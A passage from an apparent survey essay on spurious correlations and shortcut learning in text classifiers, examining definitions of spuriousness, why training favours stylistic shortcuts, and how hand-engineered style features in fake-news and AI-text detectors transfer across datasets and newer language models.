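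A better reply is to limit what the definition is used for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, and object to it only as part of a test of understanding. Joshi and colleagues separate irrelevant features from necessary ones. But they measure spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, and admit that this may make every feature spurious, since context can modify the effect of any word. Eisenstein uses informativeness as a first screen, because a feature that carries no information about the label cannot be spuriously correlated with it. Deciding which informative features are spurious still takes knowledge of the task. The statistical definition can therefore identify features that might be spurious, but cannot establish that they are.

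### Invariance: the link changes between environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, define spurious correlations by their instability. An environment is a set of examples gathered under the same conditions, such as one country, publisher or period. A feature is spurious if

Pₑ(y | xᵢ) ≠ Pₑ′(y | xᵢ)

for some pair of environments e and e′, where Pₑ is the probability within environment e. This is a different sense of "invariant" from Eisenstein's, which concerns edits to a single example.

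In an example with cows and camels, 80% of cows stand on grass in one set of photographs and 90% in another. If each set has as many camels as cows, and 20% of camels stand on grass in the first set and 10% in the second, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow is 0.8 in the first set and 0.9 in the second. Because this probability differs between the sets, the correlation between grass and cows counts as spurious, even though grass is a good predictor in both.

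The word "not" is also a spurious feature, although it passes the causal test. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions. A richer feature, such as whether the hypothesis denies something the premise states, could have a stable link to contradiction.

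In all three collections that Pudasaini and colleagues compared, human texts had more paragraphs on average than machine texts, but the averages varied widely between collections. Human texts averaged 26.4, 7.1 and 12.6 paragraphs, and machine texts 17.9, 3.8 and 9.1. An essay with 15 paragraphs has fewer than the average machine text in the first collection and more than twice as many as the average human text in the second, so no fixed cut-off would suit both.

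A label can affect a feature even if the correlation between them changes. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂, with random noise at each step. The best weight for predicting y from x₁ alone is always 1. The best weight for x₂ alone is σ² / (σ² + ½), where σ² is the variance of x₁ and of the noise in y, so the weight is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when σ² is 20. Paragraph count resembles x₂ because authorship affects it and other conditions change how strongly the two are correlated.

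Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on how researchers divide the data into environments. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that if every photograph is its own environment, the set with 80% of its cows on grass is enough to reject grass, because the other cows stand elsewhere. But a few photographs labelled "cow" with no cow in them would then count against the cow's own features. Environments that are too similar make spurious features look reliable. For example, Reuters style would look like a stable sign of truth across the ISOT corpus's 2016 and 2017 articles.

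The definition can be useful in practice if the environments are well chosen. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to prefer features whose link to the label was the same in two environments, then reversed the shortcut in the test data. These classifiers were 7 to 58 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones in all nine set-ups. However, the researchers deliberately made the shortcut stronger in one environment than in the other, which is impossible for someone who does not know what the shortcut is. A stable link to the label also does not guarantee that a predictor will generalise well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which invariant risk minimization picks an invariant predictor that does worse on new environments.

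### Purpose: spurious for a particular task

The last definition makes spuriousness relative to what the user wants. In the formal version by Steinmann and colleagues, a feature that correlates with the label is spurious if

xᵢ ∉ R(T)

where R(T) is the set of features relevant to solving task T in the intended way. Grass is irrelevant if the task is to name the animal, but relevant if the task is to name its habitat. "Not" is relevant to judging whether two sentences contradict each other, but a classifier that uses it without reading the premise is not doing that task. Paragraph count might be acceptable to a forum that wants to block unedited posts from one known bot. A university has less reason to accept it, because students can merge paragraphs and some assignments require a single one.

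Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on the developer's or user's expectations. The other definitions also depend on a purpose, because no correlation holds under all possible conditions. If features had to generalise everywhere, every correlation would be spurious. Someone therefore has to decide which conditions matter. Whether a feature works under those conditions is then a question of fact, so disliking a correlation is not enough to make it spurious.

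### What a critic of stylistic features can claim

Under the statistical definition, a critic can show from the dataset alone that sentence length or punctuation predicts the label, and therefore that a high score does not prove understanding. This is a weak criticism of a style-based detector, whose designers chose its features because they predict the label.

The causal definition supports a more serious criticism, that the style would have been the same if the label had been different. For example, a false Reuters story would still read like Reuters. The best evidence comes from comparisons in which the same author produces both true and false text, as in the experiments with the Grover network. But this criticism alone does not mean that a classifier based on style will fail. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both depend on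 the phase of the moon. Brightness has no effect on the tide, but it could be used to predict the tide fairly well for as long as the moon keeps its orbit. Similarly, publisher style could remain useful while the same publishers stay unreliable.

A critic who relies on invariance can say that a feature's link to the label changed between two named collections. The critic should compare the link itself in each collection, because a fall in accuracy could also come from a change in class proportions. The finding may not hold for untested collections.

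Under the purpose-relative definition, a correlation is spurious only with respect to a particular use, so a critic who calls it spurious must name that use. Publisher style, for example, is relevant to finding pages from unreliable outlets but spurious for judging whether a single article is true. Similarly, the claim that stylistic features do not generalise is incomplete until the critic says which texts the features were learned from and which texts they fail on.

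None of the four definitions shows whether a particular classifier uses the feature. In the MultiNLI inference dataset, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" occurs, but a network trained on the dataset may not rely on the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this for ten surface patterns. They had a language model edit each pattern out of examples without changing the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's predictions changed. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and that RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same dataset, relied on six.

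## Why training prefers the shortcut and memorises the exceptions

The fourth premise is that training gives weight to whatever predicts the label, regardless of why it does. When style predicts the label better than content does, a classifier reduces its training error more by relying on style. But neural networks also rely on shortcuts when another feature predicts the label perfectly, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Some involve memorisation, because a classifier that can store the exceptions to a shortcut gains little in training accuracy from learning a better feature.

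### Shortcuts and overfitted rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcuts with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns where the shapes are instead of what they look like, so it correctly labels new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing once the layout changes.

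Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested groups according to the tests they pass.

| Kind of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, other layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted rule | Look for an exact match among stored pictures | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | Use the location | passes | passes | fails |
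| Intended rule | Use the shape | passes | passes | passes |

An in-distribution test therefore reveals overfitting but not a shortcut, and an out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on. For example, the moons in the training pictures are smaller than the stars, so a model could also tell them apart by counting white pixels. Changing the sizes of the shapes would reveal that rule, but moving them would not.

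The classifier's design also matters. A convolutional network could not have used location here, because it processes every part of a picture in the same way.

### When style predicts better than content

Suppose a training collection has 1,000 texts, half of them fake. A classifier receives two cues, each pointing to "fake" or "real". The style cue matches the label in 95% of texts and the content cue in 80%, and their errors are independent.

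| | Content cue right | Content cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Style cue right | 760 | 190 |
| Style cue wrong | 40 | 10 |

If +1 stands for "fake" and −1 for "real", the best weight for each cue in a logistic regression is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

style: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

content: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

When the cues agree, their weights add up to 4.33 and the classifier gives its answer a probability of 98.7%. When they disagree, the style weight exceeds the content weight by 1.56, so the classifier gives the label indicated by style a probability of 83%. This matches the training collection, where style is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements. The content cue affects the classifier's confidence but never changes the predicted label.

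| Share of texts where style matches the label | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with content alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training collection) | 95% | 80% |
| 50% (style is uninformative) | 50% | 80% |
| 20% (style mostly misleads) | 20% | 80% |

Relying on style gains 15 points on the training collection and loses 60 in the last row. The loss doesn't show in the classifier's confidence, because its probabilities still come from the training collection. In the last row, both cues are wrong for 16% of texts, and the classifier assigns a probability of 98.7% to its wrong answer on each of them.

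No other rule using these two cues would be more accurate on the collection, so training has worked correctly here. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a more general trade-off, in which using a spurious correlation can reduce error on new data from the training distribution.

Content could outweigh style if the classifier had more content cues. Three independent cues, each 80% reliable, would outweigh it when they agreed (combined log-odds of 4.16, against 2.94 for style), but two would not (2.77). A detector that uses only stylistic features has no content cues.

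### Simple cues and complex ones

In many tasks the intended cue predicts the label perfectly, but networks often use other cues as well. For example, they often use the background to classify waterbirds, even though the bird's body determines the label and the background adds no information.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied one possible reason, which is that training tends to find simple rules. They count a feature as simpler if a classifier using it alone needs fewer straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. For example, if all texts with an average sentence length above 20 words were fake and all others were real, one cut-off would be enough. If the fake texts had averages of 10 to 15 or 20 to 25 words, and the real texts had all other values, the classifier would need four cut-offs.

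One experiment used artificial data with 50 features, each of which alone predicted the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut-off to do this, and the other 49 needed four. The experiment tested which features the trained networks used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label. The networks' performance fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but did not change when all 49 complex features were.

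Networks did the same with pictures that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. They used only the digit, although one network reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

The networks still preferred the simple feature when it reduced their accuracy on the usual test. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones 100%. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%, so they could learn the complex features.

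Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are usually simple, which would explain why networks rely on them so often. This is plausible for text, because a rule such as "more exclamation marks means fake" needs only one cut-off, while checking a claim against evidence requires relating many words to one another. Networks only tend to rely on simple features, but logistic regression is limited to them, because it cannot use a feature that needs four cut-offs unless someone transforms it first.

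However, most of the evidence comes from artificial data. Researchers used partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature, according to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023). The paper supplies a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

The strength of the preference also depends on how the network is trained. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks relied less on shortcuts when each training step changed the weights more. Their datasets included the stars and moons, with the usual locations reversed in 10% of training pictures.

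### How gradient descent absorbs a correlation

Gradient descent gives weight to a spurious cue even when a perfect cue is just as simple, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call this statistical skew in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and derive it exactly for two cues.

Suppose that both cues again take the values +1 and −1, but the content cue now always matches the label. The style cue matches it with probability p. Let c and s be the weights of content and style. When style matches the label, the score on the correct side is c + s, and when it does not, the score is c − s. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, which penalises each example by e^(−score) and behaves much like the loss in logistic regression. The average loss is

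L = p e^(−(c + s)) + (1 − p) e^(−(c − s))

With very small training steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

dc/dt = p e^(−(c + s)) + (1 − p) e^(−(c − s))

ds/dt = p e^(−(c + s)) − (1 − p) e^(−(c − s))

Adding and subtracting these equations separates the two groups of texts:

d(c + s)/dt = 2p e^(−(c + s))

d(c − s)/dt = 2(1 − p) e^(−(c − s))

Since both weights start at zero, the solutions are

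c + s = ln(1 + 2pt)

c − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

and the style weight is half the difference between them:

s = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The table gives the weights for p = 0.95. Its last column is the content weight divided by the style weight. A misleading style cue outweighs the correct content cue only if it is more than this many times as strong as in the training texts.

| Training time t | Content weight | Style weight | Strength of style needed to cause an error |
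|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 4.1 times |

At the first step, the style weight grows 90% as fast as the content weight, because style matches the label in most texts. The style weight later levels off at ½ ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 1.47, while the content weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of time. The relative importance of style therefore shrinks very slowly, and halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

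If the features took only the values +1 and −1, this classifier would never make a mistake, even on texts where style misleads, because c is always larger than s. Real measurements such as sentence length aren't limited to two values. If a new source had much longer sentences than any in the training collection, the style cue could outweigh the content cue, especially if training stopped early.

The result is worse when the collection has no exceptions. If p = 1, as when publisher and label always coincide, the equation for c − s gives zero throughout training, so the two weights stay equal however long it continues. On a text where style misleads, the cues then cancel exactly.

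Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect on neural networks. Their starting dataset contained each picture twice, once with an added cue that matched the label and once with a cue that did not. They then copied the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information about the pictures, but networks trained on the larger set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

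### Why a shortcut can need smaller weights

Another explanation concerns the size of the weights. An example's margin is its score, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and negative if it isn't. When a weighted sum of the features can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the maximum-margin rule, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any rule that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

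With the two cues above, the maximum-margin rule ignores style, but that changes when the content cue consists of many measurements and some examples are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more pictures of handwritten digits required larger weights. A rule that also uses style can have smaller weights than one that has to fit every example by content, because it can classify most examples by style and needs content only for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference geometric skew.

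A model can also use random noise to fit the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature had values of +1 and −1 and predicted the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, had values of +10 and −10 and matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were noise.

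Changing the score by 1 takes a weight of 1 on the perfect cue but only 0.1 on the shortcut, so the shortcut's squared weight is a hundred times smaller. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, but the classifier can fit those by giving the noise features weights that align with those examples' particular noise values. The effects of these weights on other examples mostly cancel out.

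The classifier labelled all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the rest.

Puli and colleagues also proved that a model required to have the same margin on every example would use only the perfect cue. The shortcut would raise the margin on some examples and lower it on others, so a model with equal margins cannot use it. Since the shortcut adds no information in this experiment, the model's reliance on it comes from the kind of solution that the usual loss favours.

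The factor of ten is an assumption meant to imitate how networks learn shortcuts first. Hand-engineered features can differ in scale by much more than that. A character count may be in the thousands, while the type-token ratio is at most 1. Putting every feature on the same scale before training removes the advantage of larger-scale features, but not the advantage of a feature that predicts the label better.

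These theories all assume that the input includes a perfect content cue, so they are most relevant to neural networks that read the whole text. The first example is enough to explain why a detector that receives only measurements of style relies on style.

### Predicting the text instead of the label

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn the probability of a label given the input. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, because the classifier can use any feature that separates the classes. For instance, a network that mainly recognises texture labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

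Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested classifiers that learn the probability of the input given the label, P(x | y), rather than the reverse, and use Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. For text, they trained a language model from scratch with a marker for the correct label at the start of each example. To classify a new text, they put each possible label in front of it and chose the one that made the text most probable.

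Once a discriminative classifier has found a shortcut that labels most examples correctly and confidently, it gets little further training signal from them. A generative classifier is still trained to predict the rest of the input, so it has to learn about content as well.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. In the table, "usual" is accuracy on the training distribution. Depending on the benchmark, "hard" is accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, on data from a new source, or on the worst-performing group within a new source.

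| Benchmark | Ordinary, usual | Ordinary, hard | Generative, usual | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

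The generative classifiers did better on the hard examples in all five cases, and the gain was large for Waterbirds. On the only text benchmark, accuracy on the hard examples rose by 8 points, but usual accuracy fell by almost 11. A discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class reached 58.1% on the hard examples and kept a usual accuracy of 90.1%. The two approaches also used different kinds of network, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

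A generative objective would not help in the first two-cue example. The classifier would learn that style matches the label 95% of the time and content 80%, and Bayes' rule would give the same weights of 2.94 and 1.39. Learning about content helps only if content is reliable enough to outweigh the shortcut.

### Duplicates and stored exceptions

Memorisation can raise a test score directly if some texts appear in both the training and test sets, a problem that deleting the duplicates solves. If a share d of the test texts are duplicates, and the classifier gets all of these right and a share a of the others, its measured accuracy is d + (1 − d)a. With 20% duplicates, a true accuracy of 80% would be measured as 84%, but a true accuracy of 98% would rise only to 98.4%. This is why removing the many duplicates from the ISOT corpus lowered its scores so little.

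A classifier can also memorise the training examples that contradict its shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large models tend to learn whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In a collection of 3,000 texts with the 95% style cue and the 80% content cue, following style leaves 150 exceptions, while following content leaves 600. By this account, a model large enough to memorise either set would follow style.

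The experiments compared models of different sizes on two photograph datasets and one simulated dataset. In CelebA, one of the photograph datasets, most blond people are women, so blond men are exceptions. The table shows the test error for the group with the highest error rate.

| Dataset | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
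| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models made no errors on the training examples and had lower average test error than the small models. They had learned a rule that worked for most examples and had memorised the rest. When Sagawa and colleagues made the exceptions as common as the other examples in the simulated data, larger models no longer did worse.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, examined the role of memorisation more directly. In their simulation, the shortcut matched the label in 90% of training examples and the model learned it faster than the reliable cue. They compared two versions of the data:

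- In one, the examples had no individual details by which the model could recognise them. The model learned the shortcut first, but the remaining errors then pushed it towards the reliable cue. It ended up classifying new exceptions correctly.
- In the other, each example also had random values of its own. The model used these to store the exceptions, which reduced the training error to zero. With no errors left to correct, it kept the shortcut and failed on new exceptions.

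Memorisation is not always harmful. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a method in which a language model learns facts by rote, then generalises from them after further training on their meaning. The harm in the simulation comes from combining memorisation with a shortcut.

### How much thirty features can store

A logistic regression with thirty features can memorise very little. Thomas Cover's 1965 result on linear boundaries implies that such a model, with thirty weights and a constant, can fit any labelling of 31 points, unless the points are specially arranged, and has an even chance of fitting random labels for 62. It could not memorise 150 arbitrary exceptions while also labelling the other 2,850 texts correctly.

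The number of exceptions matters more here than the total number of examples. Puli and colleagues' classifier had fewer features than training examples, so it was not especially large by the usual standard. But its 298 noise features were enough to fit all of the exceptions, which numbered about 100.

A small model can still learn shortcuts. Bayat and colleagues' first simulation suggests that a model unable to memorise will use the reliable cue, but only if it has one, and thirty measurements of style may not include one. The first example shows that if the only content cue is 80% reliable, style still determines every predicted label, even without memorisation.

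The best small model that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds used 90 features, close to the number in a typical stylistic classifier, but its training gave extra weight to the groups of exceptions. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on those groups. Adding weight requires knowing which examples are exceptions, and a collection such as ISOT contains no exceptions to weight.

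Tree ensembles can memorise much more from the same thirty features. A decision tree can keep splitting the training texts until it labels every one correctly, unless two texts with different labels have identical measurements, which rarely happens with features such as average sentence length and perplexity. The number of features therefore puts almost no limit on how many exceptions a tree can store.

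In a random forest of 200 trees, each tree usually trains on a random sample that includes about 63% of the texts, so any one exception will be in the samples of about 126 trees. If the trees are fully grown, those 126 label it correctly and outvote the others. No tree has memorised a new text with the same misleading style, and most will label it according to that style. In gradient boosting, each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so later trees fit the exceptions once the easy texts are labelled correctly.

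In one respect, trees are less prone to shortcuts than the linear classifiers above, because a feature's scale does not affect how well a cut-off separates the labels. If a single cut-off on one feature separated the classes perfectly, a tree would choose that feature first and need nothing else. But if the perfect cue needed four cut-offs, the first might separate the labels poorly, and the tree would start with a style cue that is 95% accurate instead.

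A forest's perfect score on its training texts is therefore no evidence that it has learned a good rule. A small logistic regression at least leaves the exceptions visible as training errors, which someone can examine for a common cause.

### Fingerprints of the training data

A classifier can also retain the regularities of its training set without storing any individual text. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) tested whether these regularities can be used to identify the datasets a model was trained on. Their method measures how closely the model's internal representation of each keyword aligns with each label, and uses the resulting table of keywords and labels as the model's fingerprint.

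In a controlled test, researchers trained one model on a group of datasets and another on all but one of them. They subtracted the second model's fingerprint from the first's and compared the difference with the fingerprints of models trained on single datasets. This comparison perfectly separated the omitted dataset from the others.

A more realistic test compared a model's fingerprint directly with that of a single dataset to decide whether the model had trained on it. The three tasks were identifying a writer's native language, classifying emotions, and labelling sections of medical abstracts. On average, the method did better than four existing ones, with the largest gains where the datasets differed most in meaning.

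This is good evidence that differences between datasets leave traces in a trained model, but weaker evidence about spurious correlations. The fingerprint includes every association between a keyword and a label, even those that are part of the task. The method also enters zeros for any keyword missing from a model's list, so two fingerprints can look alike partly because the models' lists contain the same words. And an association inside a model may have little effect on its predictions.

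In a logistic regression, the weights show which features the model relies on, and many of the strongest weights in Verma's classifier of ISOT articles reflected the publishers' habits.

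## AI-text detection: what happens to style features on new data

The fifth premise is that the link between style and label does not hold on new data. Several recent studies have tested this by training detectors of machine-written text on hand-engineered features, then applying them to other collections or to text from newer language models. Scores fell sharply in some tests and hardly changed in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the features, the training data and how the researchers measured the drop in scores.

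### Thirty features on two benchmarks

Pudasaini and colleagues reported some of the largest losses. They used two benchmarks from 2025 competitions, PAN and COLING. PAN is the collection of essays, news and fiction described earlier, while COLING has 26 times as many training texts and covers at least a dozen kinds of writing. For each benchmark, they cut their 38 features to 30 and trained four kinds of classifier, including XGBoost, a version of gradient boosting. They tested every classifier on both benchmarks. The table gives F1 as a percentage, and its last row gives the score for labelling every text "machine".

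| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Always "machine" | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |

XGBoost lost the most, falling from 96.94 to 67.23. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that many detectors recognise particular collections rather than machine authorship.

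Scores may fall from the first column to the second because the classifier uses rules that only work on PAN, or because COLING is harder. The third column helps to separate these causes by showing how well the same kind of classifier does on COLING after training there. The support vector machine lost 20.75 points when it moved from PAN to COLING, but scored only 0.2 points below one trained on COLING. Averaged over the four classifiers, the fall was 22.6 points and the gap from the COLING-trained versions was 4.0 points.

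XGBoost had the largest drop, scoring 11.3 points below its COLING-trained version. The random forest scored 5.4 points below its own, and logistic regression scored slightly above. One would expect this order if tree ensembles fit the details of a collection more closely than linear classifiers do.

Even allowing for task difficulty, the features perform poorly. Of the four COLING-trained classifiers, only XGBoost and the random forest beat the last row on COLING, by about one and three points respectively, and the other two fell slightly below it. Pudasaini and colleagues give error counts for the best one, the random forest, on 10,000 COLING texts. It caught 6,141 of the 6,280 machine-written texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones, or 74%. The COLING competition ranked entries by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and these counts give a macro-F1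 of only about 0.61. The paper's seventh-place ranking for this classifier therefore seems to come from comparing two different measures.

The reverse direction has the same problem. Classifiers trained on COLING scored between 78 and 83 on PAN, and Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's diversity may have made them more robust. But only logistic regression, at 82.84, was clearly above the baseline of 78.4, which requires no features. *NotAI.AI* (2026), which describes another detector, avoids this confusion by reporting the baseline (0.80) next to the F1 of its stylistic features (0.92).

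A classifier with an F1 near the baseline may also have some ability to tell the classes apart, since different mixtures of errors can give the same F1. The table is therefore weak evidence both for and against transfer. If the features hardly work on a benchmark even after training on it, that benchmark is a poor test of whether they transfer.

### How the measurements moved

The feature averages are more informative than the F1 scores. Pudasaini and colleagues published them for PAN, COLING and a third collection, built from student essays, news and stories for *Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023). Each cell gives the human average, then the machine average. The last row is the average punctuation count divided by the average number of words.

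| Feature | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Linking words and phrases | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
| Sentence-length variation | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 64.3 / 43.3 | 78.2 / 72.1 | 82.1 / 69.8 |
| Punctuation count | 132 / 97 | 46 / 39 | 109 / 74 |
| Punctuation marks per 100 words | 19.0 / 16.8 | 17.8 / 16.2 | 18.5 / 15.6 |

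The first two features changed direction between datasets. Machine texts had a higher type-token ratio than human texts on PAN, a lower one on COLING and the same one on Ghostbuster. On COLING, the ratio would push a classifier that had learned the PAN pattern towards the wrong label.

Human texts varied more in sentence length than machine texts in all three collections, but the amount of variation differed between collections. A cut-off of 11 would separate the human and machine averages well in PAN, but in the other two collections it would classify the average human text as machine-written.

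The last two rows both measure punctuation, but with different results. For the punctuation count, a cut-off halfway between the PAN averages would again label the average human text in the other collections as machine-written, mainly because those texts are shorter. For punctuation per 100 words, a single cut-off of about 17.3 separates the human and machine averages in all three collections. Individual texts will overlap a good deal, so this cut-off may not make a useful detector. But the contrast suggests that some failures to transfer come from how the feature is defined rather than from style itself.

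Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, to find out what the classifiers relied on. On PAN, the most important feature was part-of-speech diversity, which measures how evenly a text uses nouns, verbs and other word classes. On COLING, it was paragraph count, followed by how much a standard compression program could shrink the text. They argue that a classifier that detected machine authorship would have relied on the same features on both datasets.

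The paper defines part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of the word classes, but its average is about 2.3 on PAN and 12 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 word classes, and English taggers use a few dozen. The feature was probably calculated differently for the two benchmarks. If so, a PAN-trained classifier that relied on it would have received meaningless values from COLING, and part of XGBoost's drop in performance could be due to measurement error.

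The finding about paragraph count is more secure because it concerns errors within COLING. At least half of the machine texts that the random forest caught had a single paragraph, as did at least half of the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs. The classifier in effect treated a single paragraph as a sign of machine text, so removing the line breaks from an essay could change its label.

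Many of the errors were also on very short texts. The most common length was 34 words among human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written and 14 words among machine texts that were missed. Measurements such as sentence-length variation mean little in texts this short.

### Three newer language models

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the best classifier from each benchmark on texts from three language models that came out after both benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each classifier missed.

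| Source of the texts | Number of texts | PAN support vector machine | COLING random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own benchmark | – | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4 | 18.4 |

The PAN classifier did better on DeepSeek and Gemini texts than on the PAN benchmark, but it missed almost a quarter of the GPT-5.2 texts. A user could not have predicted from its PAN score which of the three models it would detect poorly.

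The random forest's low miss rates are less meaningful because a detector that flags more texts misses fewer, and this one also flagged 74% of COLING's human texts. It flagged 82% of the Gemini texts, only eight points more. The test set also contains no human texts, so either classifier's false alarm rate under these conditions is unknown.

### A surprising success on the third collection

On Ghostbuster, the two best single classifiers did poorly overall, but ensembles that combined all four kinds of classifier did much better.

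| Genre | PAN, single | COLING, single | PAN, ensemble | COLING, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 60.2 | 59.4 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| News | 55.8 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Essays | 76.1 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 92.6 |

Two-thirds of these texts are machine-written, so labelling every text "machine" would score 80. The PAN ensemble averaged 94.6, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that detectors using such features learn only patterns specific to their own benchmark.

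The ensemble's 30-point lead over a single classifier on Ghostbuster is also hard to explain. An ensemble can beat one of its members by that much only if the other members are much better or make very different mistakes, and the paper doesn't give their scores on Ghostbuster. It describes the ensemble as averaging probabilities in one place and as majority voting in another. The single classifiers were the best on their own benchmarks, so a different member may have been far better on Ghostbuster.

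The PAN ensemble beat the COLING one despite much less varied training data, probably because PAN resembles Ghostbuster. Both consist of essays, news and fiction, and their texts average between about 475 and 700 words, against about 250 for COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues attribute the weaker results on stories to Wikipedia's encyclopaedic style, apparently because they took the subset's label, "WP", to mean Wikipedia. According to Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, those texts are stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for fiction.

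### Training on thirty language models

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of transfer in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They measured 284 features in texts from 30 language models and ten kinds of writing, including reviews, news, stories and scientific prose, then trained a linear support vector machine. Average recall in the table is the same as balanced accuracy, the measure used in the studies of Twitter bots.

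| Test | Average recall | AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of writing and same models | 0.838 | 0.969 | 0.832 |
| Four new kinds of writing, by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol | 0.812 | 0.883 | 0.811 |
| One kind of writing and one model family left out | 0.808 | 0.951 | 0.602 |

The detector's average recall fell by only about three points in each test. Despite the low macro-F1 in the last row, the classifier still ranked machine texts above human ones very well, with an AUC of 0.951. El Attar and colleagues explain that scores can shift relative to the cut-off while the ranking stays largely intact. Precision also falls when one class is much larger than the other, as in the earlier university example.

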